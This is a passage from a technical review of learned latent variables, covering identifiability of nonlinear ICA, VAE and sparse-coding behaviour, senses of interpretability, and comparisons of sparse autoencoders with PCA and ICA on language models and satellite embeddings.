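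They then kept the basis functions that SAEs had learned and replaced the encoder with iterative inference. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned functions pointed in the wrong directions. More data did not close the SAE's gap. With 100 latent variables, the MCC of classical sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 samples, but with 10,000 latent variables it was only about 0.3. There is an encoder gap, but at large sizes learning the basis functions is the harder problem for both methods.

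One cause is rarity, because a basis function that is active in one patch in a thousand receives a useful correction only that often. Vafaii and colleagues show that if the frequencies of K basis functions fall as 1/rank, ordinary gradient descent takes at least K times as long to correct the slowest errors as the fastest. Their method rescales the updates to cancel this effect. On artificial data with 16,384 features, it recovered more of the true basis functions than the SAEs did and detected the rarest quarter of the features better. It also scored higher than SAEs on tests with a language model's activity, but it needs repeated inference steps.

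### Why independence is not enough

All these models have a linear decoder, which can only add weighted latent variables together. Linear ICA recovers its sources if at most one is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to identify the sources if the decoder can be any smooth, invertible function.

Their construction works for any two continuous variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other. Keep the first as it is, y₁ = x₁. Replace the second with its rank among the values that are possible for that x₁:

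y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

For every value of x₁, y₂ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. No information is lost, because x₂ can be computed from y₁ and y₂.

The tilted square, in which points are spread evenly over the region |x₁| + |x₂| < 1, makes this concrete. For a given x₁, x₂ lies between −(1 − |x₁|) and 1 − |x₁|, so

y₂ = ½ + x₂/(2(1 − |x₁|))

The points (0, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.125) both have y₂ = 0.75, since each lies three quarters of the way along the range of x₂ at its value of x₁. The independent sources of this square are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, but the construction gives x₁, an equal mixture of the two, as an independent component.

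Starting from x₂, or from x₁ and x₂ after any rotation, gives more solutions. One can also turn y₁ and y₂ into Gaussian variables by stretching each separately, and then rotate them by any angle without making them dependent. The shape of the distributions doesn't help identify the original variables, because stretching can give each output any shape. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), independence and a noiseless decoder are not enough for any meaningful guarantee of recovery.

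### Assumptions that restore recovery

To recover the sources, a model needs information beyond their independence at a single moment, such as how they change over time. Suppose the two sources of the tilted square drift slowly and independently. At x₁ = 0.75, a step of 0.1 in x₂ changes y₂ by 0.2, but at x₁ = 0 the same step changes it by only 0.05. The value of y₁ therefore predicts how fast y₂ moves, which shows that the solution is false. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes two methods that provably recover the sources under different assumptions about their structure in time.

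A second remedy uses an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, observed alongside the data. The sources must be independent within each class, and their distributions must differ enough between classes. Suppose that in a second class x₁ + x₂ is always negative. Then y₂ can only lie between 0 and 0.5 when x₁ = 0, but it can take any value between 0 and 1 when x₁ = −0.5. The outputs are therefore independent in the first class but dependent in the second, and the same decoder must be used for both classes. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits the breakthrough to work by Hyvärinen and colleagues in 2019 and Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020.

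The third remedy is sparsity in the decoder, where each source affects only some of the observed variables. If one source affects only the left half of a patch and another only the right half, any mixture of the two affects the whole patch, so the true sources give the decoder with the fewest connections. According to *DSReg* (2026), Zheng and colleagues proved in 2022 that suitable sparsity recovers the sources up to their order. In linear models, sparsity can also take the place of non-Gaussianity. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists another remedy, which is to restrict the decoder to a narrower class of functions. Isolated photographs have no time order or labels, so only these last two remedies can be used on them without further data.

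### Complete or sparse

Labels can also help by giving a network a task. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied networks that learn to classify inputs x = g(z), where g is an unknown nonlinear function of the latent variables z. They assumed the log-odds of the classes are linear in z. The network computes its activity h from x and predicts the classes through a linear readout U. To predict perfectly, Uh must equal the true log-odds, apart from a constant shared by all classes. If the network has enough units, the part of h that the readout uses must therefore be linear in z, however nonlinear g is.

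"Enough" means at least as many units as there are independent directions in z that affect the labels. With fewer units, the best activity is generally nonlinear in z, and recovery fails. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight such directions and between two and ten units. With fewer than eight units, nonlinear encoders predicted the labels better than linear ones, and with eight or more, both were almost perfect.

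Zhou and Klindt give two ways to separate latent variables that have been recovered only as a linear mixture. The first applies when there is exactly one unit per latent variable, the latent variables are positive and exponentially distributed, and the network keeps its activity positive and small. For example, when both are scaled to variance 1, a unit that follows one exponential variable has a mean square of 2, while a unit that adds two such variables equally has a mean square of 3. Keeping activity small therefore favours units that each follow one variable. In simulations, the units separated the variables in this way only when the latent variables were sparse and the units could not go negative.

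The second way to recover z uses sparsity. Suppose at most k latent variables are active at a time, and the labels depend on z only through a smaller number of linear measurements. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries. If the measurements map no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero, different codes always give different measurements, and sparse coding can recover z from the network's activity. Both results depend on the assumption about the log-odds and apply to the best possible network, which training may not reach.

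Some evidence suggests that trained networks are close to linear in this sense. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity of a network trained on images when it was shown photographs of a dog, a cat, and both together. The activity for the joint picture was close to the sum of the activities for the separate ones. Over ten examples, this effect was statistically significant in the network's activity but not in the pixels. This tests only whether the activities for a few concepts add up, which is necessary for linearity but not sufficient.

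### Why VAEs tend towards PCA

An ordinary VAE makes none of these assumptions. Its latent variables still often line up with recognisable factors, such as the angle of a face, even though its Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation and so does not favour these factors over rotated mixtures of them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder's simplified noise model, in which each latent variable has its own noise level and the noise is uncorrelated across variables.

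They illustrate the effect with a linear decoder from two latent variables to three outputs:

(s₁, s₂) → (4s₁ + s₂, −3s₁ + s₂, 5s₁ − s₂)

Noise with variances v₁ and v₂ in the latent variables adds an average squared error of 50v₁ + 3v₂, where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. The second term of the VAE's objective limits the total precision, which roughly fixes the product v₁v₂. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 · 3) = 24.5, reached when the first variable has much less noise than the second. Rotating the latent variables by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves noiseless reconstruction unchanged, but the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

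The best rotation makes the columns orthogonal, which here lowers the error to 23.2. For a linear decoder, this gives the PCA directions. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the same pressure toward orthogonality acts on a nonlinear decoder around each data point, so small changes in different latent variables tend to move the output in orthogonal directions.

Their experiments support this explanation. On images of simple shapes, they measured how far each decoder was from orthogonal, where 0 is perfectly orthogonal. A VAE with a raised β scored 0.76, and a random decoder scored 1.86. When they allowed correlated noise in the encoder, which removes the shortcut, the VAE scored 1.73. Like PCA, such a VAE relies on differences in variance, so even when it aligns latent variables neatly, they need not be the independent sources of the data.

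### VAEs on natural image patches

On photographs, a linear decoder with this Gaussian prior would learn the global waves of PCA. A sparse prior, such as a Laplace distribution, removes the rotational symmetry. This gives the sparse coding model with a learned encoder, and VAEs of this type learn localised, oriented patterns.

Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, trained such a model on 40-by-40-pixel patches from van Hateren's photographs and tested whether its uncertainty made sense. A patch without contrast carries no information, so its posterior should equal the prior, and the posterior should narrow as contrast rises. The posterior means behaved as expected, but the variances did not.

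If a patch is x = as plus noise of standard deviation σ_N, and the single latent variable s has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the posterior variance of s is 1/(1 + a²/σ_N²). This is the same for every patch, faint or strong. Catoni and colleagues added one more latent variable, c, which multiplies the whole output, so that x = c · As plus noise. With a single s, the posterior variance becomes 1/(1 + c²a²/σ_N²), which is 1 when c is 0 and falls to 0.1 when ca is three times σ_N.

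With this variable, the model's uncertainty varied with contrast as it should, even though the total number of latent variables was unchanged. The encoder also learned a form of divisive normalisation. The added variable captures the dependence on contrast that remains after linear filtering. The model stays almost as easy to interpret, since each basis function keeps its shape and only its strength changes.

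The Poisson VAE changes the latent variables themselves into counts of spikes. Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, show how this ties information to energy. Let r₀ be a unit's usual firing rate and q the factor by which a particular input changes it. The second term of the objective is then

r₀ · (q ln q − q + 1)

Doubling the rate of a unit that usually fires once per patch adds 0.39 nats to the KL term, and doubling a rate of 0.1 adds 0.039. The same relative change therefore adds less when the usual rate is low. In a Gaussian VAE, shifting a latent variable by a given amount adds the same number of nats whatever its usual level.

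With a linear decoder, the reconstruction error also penalizes high rates. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so random variation in a unit with rate r and basis function a adds r|a|² to the average squared error. This penalty is proportional to the rate, like the absolute-value penalty in sparse coding, and Vafaii and Yates describe a spiking form of sparse coding as a special case of the model. When they raised the weight β, the Poisson model became sparser and fired less. A Gaussian VAE with ReLU applied to its latent variables did not change, so keeping the values nonnegative does not explain the result. The Poisson VAE gives a reason for sparseness that linear filters do not, but its experiments do not show that its basis functions are better.

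### Structure that PCA cannot see

A nonlinear model could in principle find latent variables that every linear method misses, and Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, worked out a case exactly. Their data have d dimensions and contain two hidden directions, u and v, with latent variables λ and ν:

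x = λu + S(νv + noise)

The matrix S shrinks the data along v until the variance there equals the noise variance. The variables λ and ν are dependent but uncorrelated. For example, λ can be Gaussian with ν = (λ² − 1)/√2, which is large when λ is far from zero. As a result, u can be found from the covariance matrix, but v cannot.

Their autoencoder has a single unit with weights w of length one, and rebuilds x as w · g(w·x). Writing t for w·x, the squared error is |x|² + g(t)² − 2t·g(t), so only the average of the last two terms depends on w. For a linear unit, g(t) = t, these terms sum to −t², and minimising their average gives PCA. With other functions g, the error also depends on further statistics of the data. The table gives the predictions for training by gradient descent, with some exceptions for particular distributions.

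| Unit | Finds u | Finds v when λ²ν has a nonzero average | Finds v when only λ³ν does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | no | no |
| Quadratic | no | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | no |
| tanh | yes | no | yes |
| Sigmoid | yes | yes | yes |

With tanh, the two terms are the same for t and −t, so they respond only to even-order statistics, such as the fourth-order average of λ³ν. ReLU treats positive and negative t differently, so it responds to the third-order average of λ²ν. A nonlinear unit therefore finds hidden structure only if it matches the kind of dependence in the data.

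The number of samples needed grows only in proportion to d. When the hidden direction is independent of everything else, as in the problem that Ricci and colleagues studied, the best efficient algorithms need about d² samples. The dependence reduces this number because once a method has found u, the values of λ help it find v.

The nonlinear autoencoders found v, although their reconstruction error on new data was higher than the linear autoencoder's. Choosing the model with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked the linear one, which missed v. Conde Mendes and colleagues propose testing the learned direction on a small labelled task instead, such as predicting whether a sample's value along v is positive or negative.

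## What makes a latent variable interpretable, and what a linear baseline tests

Conde Mendes and colleagues could tell that an autoencoder had found v because they had put v into the data. Nobody knows the true latent variables of photographs, or of a language model's internal activity, so researchers often judge a latent variable by whether it is interpretable. They use that word in at least four senses, and a variable can be interpretable in some senses but not others.

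### Four senses of interpretable

In the simplest sense, a latent variable is interpretable if one picture shows what it does. In a linear model of patches, that picture is the variable's basis function. Klindt and colleagues put the idea more generally, saying that a person could predict how changing an interpretable variable affects the input.

A variable can also be interpretable in terms of the inputs that activate it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which they take to be a quality that words can describe. For an image patch, the concept might be a vertical edge near the centre with the lighter side on the left.

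Researchers can also test the description by having a person or a language model use it to predict the variable's activity on new inputs. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored SAE units this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They recorded each unit's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The language model GPT-4 wrote a description of the unit from five of the fragments with the highest activity. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the unit's activity on five other high-activity fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

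In a simpler version, the second model only predicts whether the unit is active, and the score is the share of correct answers. Suppose an edge unit has activity 0, 0, 8, 0 and 5 on five patches, and the second model uses the unit's description to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.81, and the share of correct yes-or-no answers is 0.8. The simpler score depends heavily on the test inputs. For a unit that is active on 1% of inputs, always answering no would score 0.99 on a random sample. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore used 50 active and 50 inactive sequences for each unit, so that always answering no scores 0.5.

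In the strictest sense, a latent variable is interpretable only if it matches a known cause. On artificial data, one can compare it with the true latent variables. Inside a language model, one can change the variable and watch the output, as *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does. If a feature seems to carry the continent of a city, one can set it to its value for Tokyo while the model completes a sentence about the continent of Paris. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, but with the same change, the model should still give French as the language of Paris. The cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly, the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

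A feature with no effect scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation. Swapping the model's entire representation of the city would ideally score 1 on cause and 0 on isolation. Both average 0.5, so only an average clearly above 0.5 is evidence of a separate feature.

### Four filters from image patches

Even a linear filter can be interpretable in some of the four senses and not in others. The table applies all four to a PCA wave, an ICA edge filter, one of the checkerboards that Bell and Sejnowski's ICA also learned, and a random whitening filter. The entries are judgements based on how such filters respond, not measurements.

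| Filter | One picture | One kind of input | Predictable from a description | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA wave | Yes | No, nearly every patch contains some of it | Roughly for coarse waves, hardly for fine ones | Only in images built from gratings |
| Edge filter | Yes | Mostly, edges at one place and angle | Fairly well | Unproven in photographs |
| Checkerboard | Yes | Fine detail in one spot | Poorly by eye | Perhaps the pixel grid |
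| Random whitening filter | Yes, but it looks like noise | No, any strong contrast | Size only, not sign | None |

Every linear filter passes the picture test, including the random one, so passing it is weak evidence of meaning.

Sparse responses are not enough to make a latent variable interpretable either. Random whitening filters also have peaked outputs. Eichhorn and colleagues used a shuffling test to trace this to many ICA outputs being large in the same patches, probably those with high contrast. A person could infer little more than strong contrast from a random filter's large response, whether positive or negative.

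The coarsest PCA waves are easy to describe, for example as lighter on the left than on the right, and a person could predict their coefficients quite well by eye. But a shadow, a tree trunk and a gradual change in the sky can all produce the same coefficient, so the wave does not represent one kind of thing.

Whether a filter matches a cause depends on the data. Olshausen and Field built artificial images from gratings, so gratings are the true causes of those images, and a localised edge would be a mixture of many gratings. In photographs, an edge may come from the border of an object, a shadow or a stripe on a surface. ICA also returns different edges from different starting points.

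### Why some units have no single picture

A linear unit has one template, its filter w, which determines its response to every patch. The filter (1, −1)/√2 gives 1.41 for both (1, −1) and (3, 1), because the two patches differ by (2, 2), which is at right angles to the filter. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, note that the patches that give a linear unit the same response form a flat surface at right angles to its template. Applying a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the response leaves these surfaces flat. An SAE unit trained directly on pixels therefore also has one template, along with a threshold.

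In sparse coding, a unit's response also depends on the other units. Suppose the basis functions are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, with a penalty of 0.1. Near the patch (1, 0.02), only the first function is active, and its coefficient is x₁ − 0.1. Near (1, 0.5), the third function is active too, and the first coefficient is x₁ − x₂ − 0.06. The first unit's filter is therefore (1, 0) near the first patch and (1, −1) near the second. The basis function (1, 0) still shows what the unit adds to a reconstruction, but no single picture shows what activates it.

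Such a unit can still be more selective than a linear one. Paiton and colleagues examined 100 sparse coding units in each network and took 600 flat slices through the space of images for each unit. In nearly all slices relevant to the data, the contours of equal response curved away from the origin, so the response fell as the image departed from the preferred pattern. The curvature increased as the code became more overcomplete. A linear unit's response is unaffected by any change at right angles to its template. Requiring one picture per unit would therefore rule out some of the most selective units.

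### The argument for baselines

The argument for comparing nonlinear latent variables with PCA and ICA has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any direction in structured data earns some score on a test of interpretability.
2. PCA and ICA find their directions under simple, stated assumptions, namely that variance matters (PCA) or that independence matters (ICA).
3. Therefore, only the margin over PCA and ICA supports a more complex method.

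Results on image patches support the claim that any direction gets some score. Olshausen and Field's basis functions already gave sparse coefficients at their random starting values. For language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the encoder's filters or the decoder's basis functions fixed at random values, and some of these came close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests.

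However, their closest match was only partly random. Its basis functions could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so a basis function that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. This result shows that SAEs need not move far from a random start, but it doesn't show that random directions do as well. The fully frozen versions are a better test of that.

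The simplicity of PCA and ICA matters because the alternatives can require a lot of computing. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the example of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for one family of language models, which took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The three usual comparisons support different conclusions. Beating random directions shows that the method learned something from the data, but how much it shows depends on how the directions are drawn. Uniformly random directions ignore the data, while directions drawn with the data's covariance favour high variance. Random whitening uses all of the covariance, so a method that beats it must have found structure that the covariance does not capture.

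If a method beats PCA on a test, ranking directions by variance is not enough for that test. PCA is a weak baseline because it can return only orthogonal directions and so cannot recover features that overlap. On image patches, ICA already beats PCA when the test is resemblance to simple cells.

A method that beats ICA benefits from something ICA lacks, such as an overcomplete code, thresholds or interactions between units. Finding out which of these is responsible would require adding them to ICA one at a time or removing them from the other method.

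Learned filters can look striking even when a model does no better than a linear baseline. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a model with binary hidden units, trained on 40,000 whitened patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Its 196 filters were fairly similar to those of ICA, so their appearance alone gives no reason to prefer the nonlinear model.

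### Conditions of a fair comparison

The margin is informative only if the test treats both methods alike, which is hard because they differ in size. PCA and ICA return at most one component per input dimension, while SAEs often have 32 units per dimension. If one random direction in a thousand tracked a given concept, an SAE with 73,728 units would contain about 74 such directions, and a set of 2,304 components about two. Any test that picks the best unit for a concept therefore favours the larger set, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that size alone can inflate such scores. Comparing the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size controls for this, as does cutting the SAE down to as many units as ICA has components.

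The effect can also be reversed in tests that remove a fixed number of units and measure the damage. Removing 500 units takes away a large share of an ICA basis but a tiny share of an SAE.

SAE units are never negative, but PCA and ICA outputs can be. An edge filter responds positively to an edge that is light on the left and negatively to one that is light on the right, so one description of its active inputs would have to cover both. Setting the negative values to zero solves this but discards half of what the component detects. Liu and Han instead split each output s into two units, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), so that s = −3 becomes 0 and 3. Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers s exactly, and each unit can have its own description. The split doubles the number of units, and the unit count has to include all of them.

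Even after each PCA component is split into a positive and a negative side, far more units are active at once than in an SAE. A PCA coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so one of its two sides is active for nearly every input. With 2,304 components, about 2,304 units are active at once, compared with between 80 and 320 in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained. A description of a PCA unit then has to account for many weak responses that may mean nothing. To test whether this explained the advantage of SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the K strongest PCA or ICA outputs for each input, with K equal to the average number of active SAE units. They found that it explained only a small part of the advantage.

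Poor tuning can also make a baseline look weak. Cunningham and colleagues fitted PCA to as much data as their SAEs, but ICA to only about 4 million activity vectors because it converged slowly. Liu and Han criticise the software used for that ICA baseline and argue that standard FastICA is unreliable on language models. They tested it on a million activity vectors from each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and the fits for only two layers met the usual stopping rule. Ten passed when they scaled every vector to length one and required only 95% of the components to stabilise. For the remaining layers, they halved the number of components until the fit passed. These changes make the baseline stronger, but fits that pass the looser rule can include components that have not settled, which Liu and Han mark as unstable. In the dispute over brain imaging, Calhoun and colleagues likewise blamed ICA's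 failures on its settings.

Description-based scores may favour simple features over informative ones. Among the first five SAE units that Cunningham and colleagues list for one layer, a unit for the letter W scored 0.55 and a unit for legal terms and court cases 0.19. A heavy-tailed unit is easier to describe from its strongest examples because they make up more of its activity. The strongest 1% of values contribute 8% of the mean square for a Gaussian variable, 16% for a Laplace variable, and 35% for a variable with density proportional to exp(−|u|^0.5).

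ICA looks for such heavy tails, so this kind of score could favour it. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs to respond by shortening the text and checking whether the component stayed among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in three language models. Many of the easiest components to describe therefore respond to single words or short phrases. The correlation between kurtosis and description scores was much weaker, below 0.25, in Cunningham and colleagues' data. The bias probably exists, but it cannot explain most of the variation in scores.

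The margin also has to exceed the noise in the test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and argued that a trustworthy score should track an SAE's true quality where this is known, rise during training, change little between repeated runs and separate SAEs that differ. One test removes the units most relevant to a class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to a classifier for that class with the damage to classifiers for other classes. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, removing 50 units, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 units removed, scores on this test and a related one fell as the SAE trained. Comparisons that rest on either test deserve little weight.

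Peng and colleagues object to judging SAEs against classifiers trained with labels. Such a classifier, applied to the language model's activity, often detects a known concept better than SAE units do. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the activity it rebuilds, and they see the value of SAEs in listing concepts that nobody had specified. Their objection is reasonable for baselines that use labels, but PCA and ICA also find their directions without labels, so both methods remain fair baselines for discovering concepts.

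Labels are needed to find which components carry a given attribute. For both PCA and SAEs, Huang and colleagues selected the components using a linear classifier with a sparsity penalty. PCA only rotates the activity, and the rotation can be reversed exactly, but an SAE's reconstruction error enters the language model with every intervention. A low score for the SAE can therefore reflect poor reconstruction as well as poor features.

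### Fit, filters and independence come apart

Choosing the model that fits the data best does not avoid these difficulties. The spherical model, which has no preferred filters, fits image patches better than ICA, whose edge filters are far easier to describe. Independence is not enough either, because a nonlinear model can produce independent outputs that correspond to no cause at all. Density fit, the look of the filters and independence would each rank the models differently, and none of them measures whether a person can understand the latent variables.

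Low reconstruction error also doesn't show that a model has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on it. All four captured most of the variance, but three recovered only a small fraction of the features, mostly the most frequent ones.

Language data give a similar result with human judges. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared non-negative sparse codes for words with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The two methods predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but they differed on a test of interpretability. People saw the words with the highest values on a latent variable, plus one word that didn't belong, and they spotted the intruder far more often with the sparse codes.

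A high interpretability score also does not show that a variable is useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their description scores with how well their units could steer a model's output towards a chosen concept. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. When Wang and colleagues selected the units most effective for steering, the correlation fell to about zero.

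## Results of comparing learned features with PCA and ICA

Since at least 2017, researchers have compared learned features with PCA and ICA components on artificial images, language models, satellite data and particle detectors. Learned features usually give clearly better reconstructions. Their advantage on interpretability tests is smaller, and on several tests ICA or a partly random model comes close to them.

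### Two early comparisons

In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a raised weight β. They compared it with other nonlinear models and with PCA and ICA on images of simple shapes whose position, size and rotation they controlled. They generated pairs of images that shared one property, such as size, and differed in the others, then measured how much each latent variable changed within a pair. A variable that tracks only size does not change between shapes of equal size, so a simple classifier can identify the shared property from these changes. On this test, the β-VAE scored far above PCA and ICA, but PCA, a linear method, scored above an ordinary VAE, which is nonlinear.

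Language models have no known causes to compare learned features with, so Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions of the features instead. They studied Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activity after each layer is a list of 512 numbers. For each layer, they trained an SAE with 1,024 units and scored 150 of them. They also scored 150 each of the original coordinates, random directions, PCA components and ICA components. Each score is the correlation between the actual activity of a unit or direction and the activity that GPT-3.5 predicts from GPT-4's description of it, over ten test fragments totaling 640 tokens.

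One SAE unit, which GPT-4 described as responding to actions by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so the description was slightly worse than an uninformative one.

SAE units scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the final layer they showed almost no improvement. The original coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions.

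Cunningham and colleagues checked several other explanations for the SAEs' lead in early layers. Half the test fragments contain strong activity by design, because a random sample of 640 tokens would miss most of a rare unit's activity. When they used only random fragments, all the scores fell, but the SAEs stayed ahead, especially in early layers. SAEs with fewer units than the activity has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the lead did not depend on an overcomplete code.

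The researchers suggested that the SAEs' lead may shrink with depth because SAEs work less well in later layers, or because the scoring fails there. The scoring gives the describing model only the input text, while units in later layers are often best explained by their effect on the output. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations. The lead over ICA in early layers may also be overstated, since Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to less data than the SAEs, using software that Liu and Han later criticised.

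In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE units with PCA components by editing the activity of a larger model, Pythia-410M. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the model on a variant with a different name, copied feature values from the variant into the original one by one, and measured how close the output came to that for the variant. SAE units needed fewer copied features and smaller edits than PCA components to bring the output equally close. An SAE trained without a sparseness penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparseness was responsible. The SAEs also lost information, since replacing one layer's activity in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it is undecided among, from 25 to 40.

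### ICA on language models in 2026

Liu and Han revisited ICA in June 2026, using their improved fitting procedure on one million activity vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA components had the highest kurtosis, as expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. SAE directions had the next highest, well above random directions, although SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. Both kinds of learned direction therefore have heavy-tailed activations.

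Liu and Han had annotators, rather than an automated system, label 150 randomly chosen components, 50 from each model, and test each label on new sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" had a value of −22.4 on that word in a sentence about going out to play after homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the value to −1.0. Only 8 of the 150 components had no clear label, and the annotators were highly confident in 127 labels. A second annotator judged 121 of these 127 fully supported and 6 partly supported.

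These numbers are high, but they have no baseline because nobody labelled PCA components, random directions or SAE units in the same way. The second annotator could also see the first one's label, and the sample left out components that had not settled during fitting. The audit shows that people can often describe an ICA component, but not that ICA components are easier to describe than other directions.

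Liu and Han included PCA and ICA as baselines in a test called sparse probing, which measures how well a concept can be detected from a few units. For a concept such as world news, the test picks the units whose average activity differs most between articles with and without the concept, trains a classifier on those units alone, and scores it on new articles. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently beat PCA. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries. ICA had at most 2,304 components on that layer, while the public SAE has about 16,000 units.

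ICA also did better than the SAEs in a test that removes the units most relevant to a class and compares the damage to different classifiers, though the SAEs caught up when many units were removed. This result deserves little weight because Chanin found, on artificial data with known features, that the test's score at its usual setting of ten removed units had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Liu and Han themselves caution against relying on the test alone.

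ICA and SAEs find overlapping but different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity. Most similarities were moderate, though examples ranged from about 0.1 to 0.75. When the similarity was low, the nearest SAE unit was usually inactive on the text that activated the component most. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE units mostly peaked on single words, while one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

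### Satellite embeddings

Descriptions written by language models don't transfer easily to data that isn't text, so *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared SAE units with maps. The data were embeddings, lists of numbers in which a neural network summarises a year of satellite observations of one 10 by 10 metre spot. They came from two networks, AlphaEarth, which uses 64 numbers per spot, and Tessera, which uses 128.

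They trained SAEs with 1,024 basis functions and compared them with PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation (a linear code that allows no negative coefficients) and the raw coordinates. They also trained an SAE with basis functions fixed at random values, so only its encoder could learn. The table gives the share of variance each code explained with 16 active features per spot.

| Code | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
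|---|---|---|
| First 16 principal components | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| SAE with random basis functions | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Trained SAE | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The trained SAEs beat every baseline at every level of sparseness. On AlphaEarth, they left an eighth as much variance unexplained as the SAE with random basis functions, so learning the basis functions greatly improves reconstruction. The comparison with PCA favors the SAE, because PCA uses the same 16 components for every spot, while the SAE chooses 16 of 1,024. Recording that choice takes about 116 bits per spot (log₂ of the number of possible sets) in addition to the coefficients, so the SAE's code can carry more information than PCA's with the same number of active features.

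In the concept test, Benson and colleagues measured how features aligned with 20 groups of land-cover classes, such as water and cropland. They scored each feature with the AUROC, the probability that a random spot inside a class gets a higher value than a random spot outside it, which is 0.5 by chance. A feature counted as aligned with a group if it reached 0.65 in either direction for at least one of the group's classes. The typical raw coordinate was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups and the typical principal component with 9, while 88% of the active units in one type of SAE were aligned with at most one.

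Alignment with at most one group is weak evidence that the units are specific, because 80% of them were aligned with no group. The SAE with random basis functions did just as well, with 89% of its units aligned with at most one group. Sparseness alone explains this. A unit that is active on a share p of a class and nowhere else ranks those spots above all others and ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2. It reaches the 0.65 needed for alignment only if p is at least 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 units active at a time, the average unit is active on 1.6% of spots, so few units can be aligned with any group.

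SAE units were also worse detectors than the raw coordinates. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific feature for each concept group, the SAE units had a mean AUROC of 0.75 for their own group, and the raw coordinates had 0.84. The trained SAE did slightly outperform the random one on other measures. For example, at a looser threshold of 0.60, 140 map classes had at least one matching unit in the trained SAE, compared with 129 in the random one.

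The typical SAE unit's activity also lost most of its correlation within 20 to 33 km on the ground, compared with 200 to 270 km for components of PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation. The random SAE again matched the trained ones, at 23 km. Benson and colleagues found that the leading SAE units were in effect pieces of the leading principal components, each covering one region of the world. The shorter range therefore does not mean that the SAE found new kinds of structure.

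### A neutrino detector

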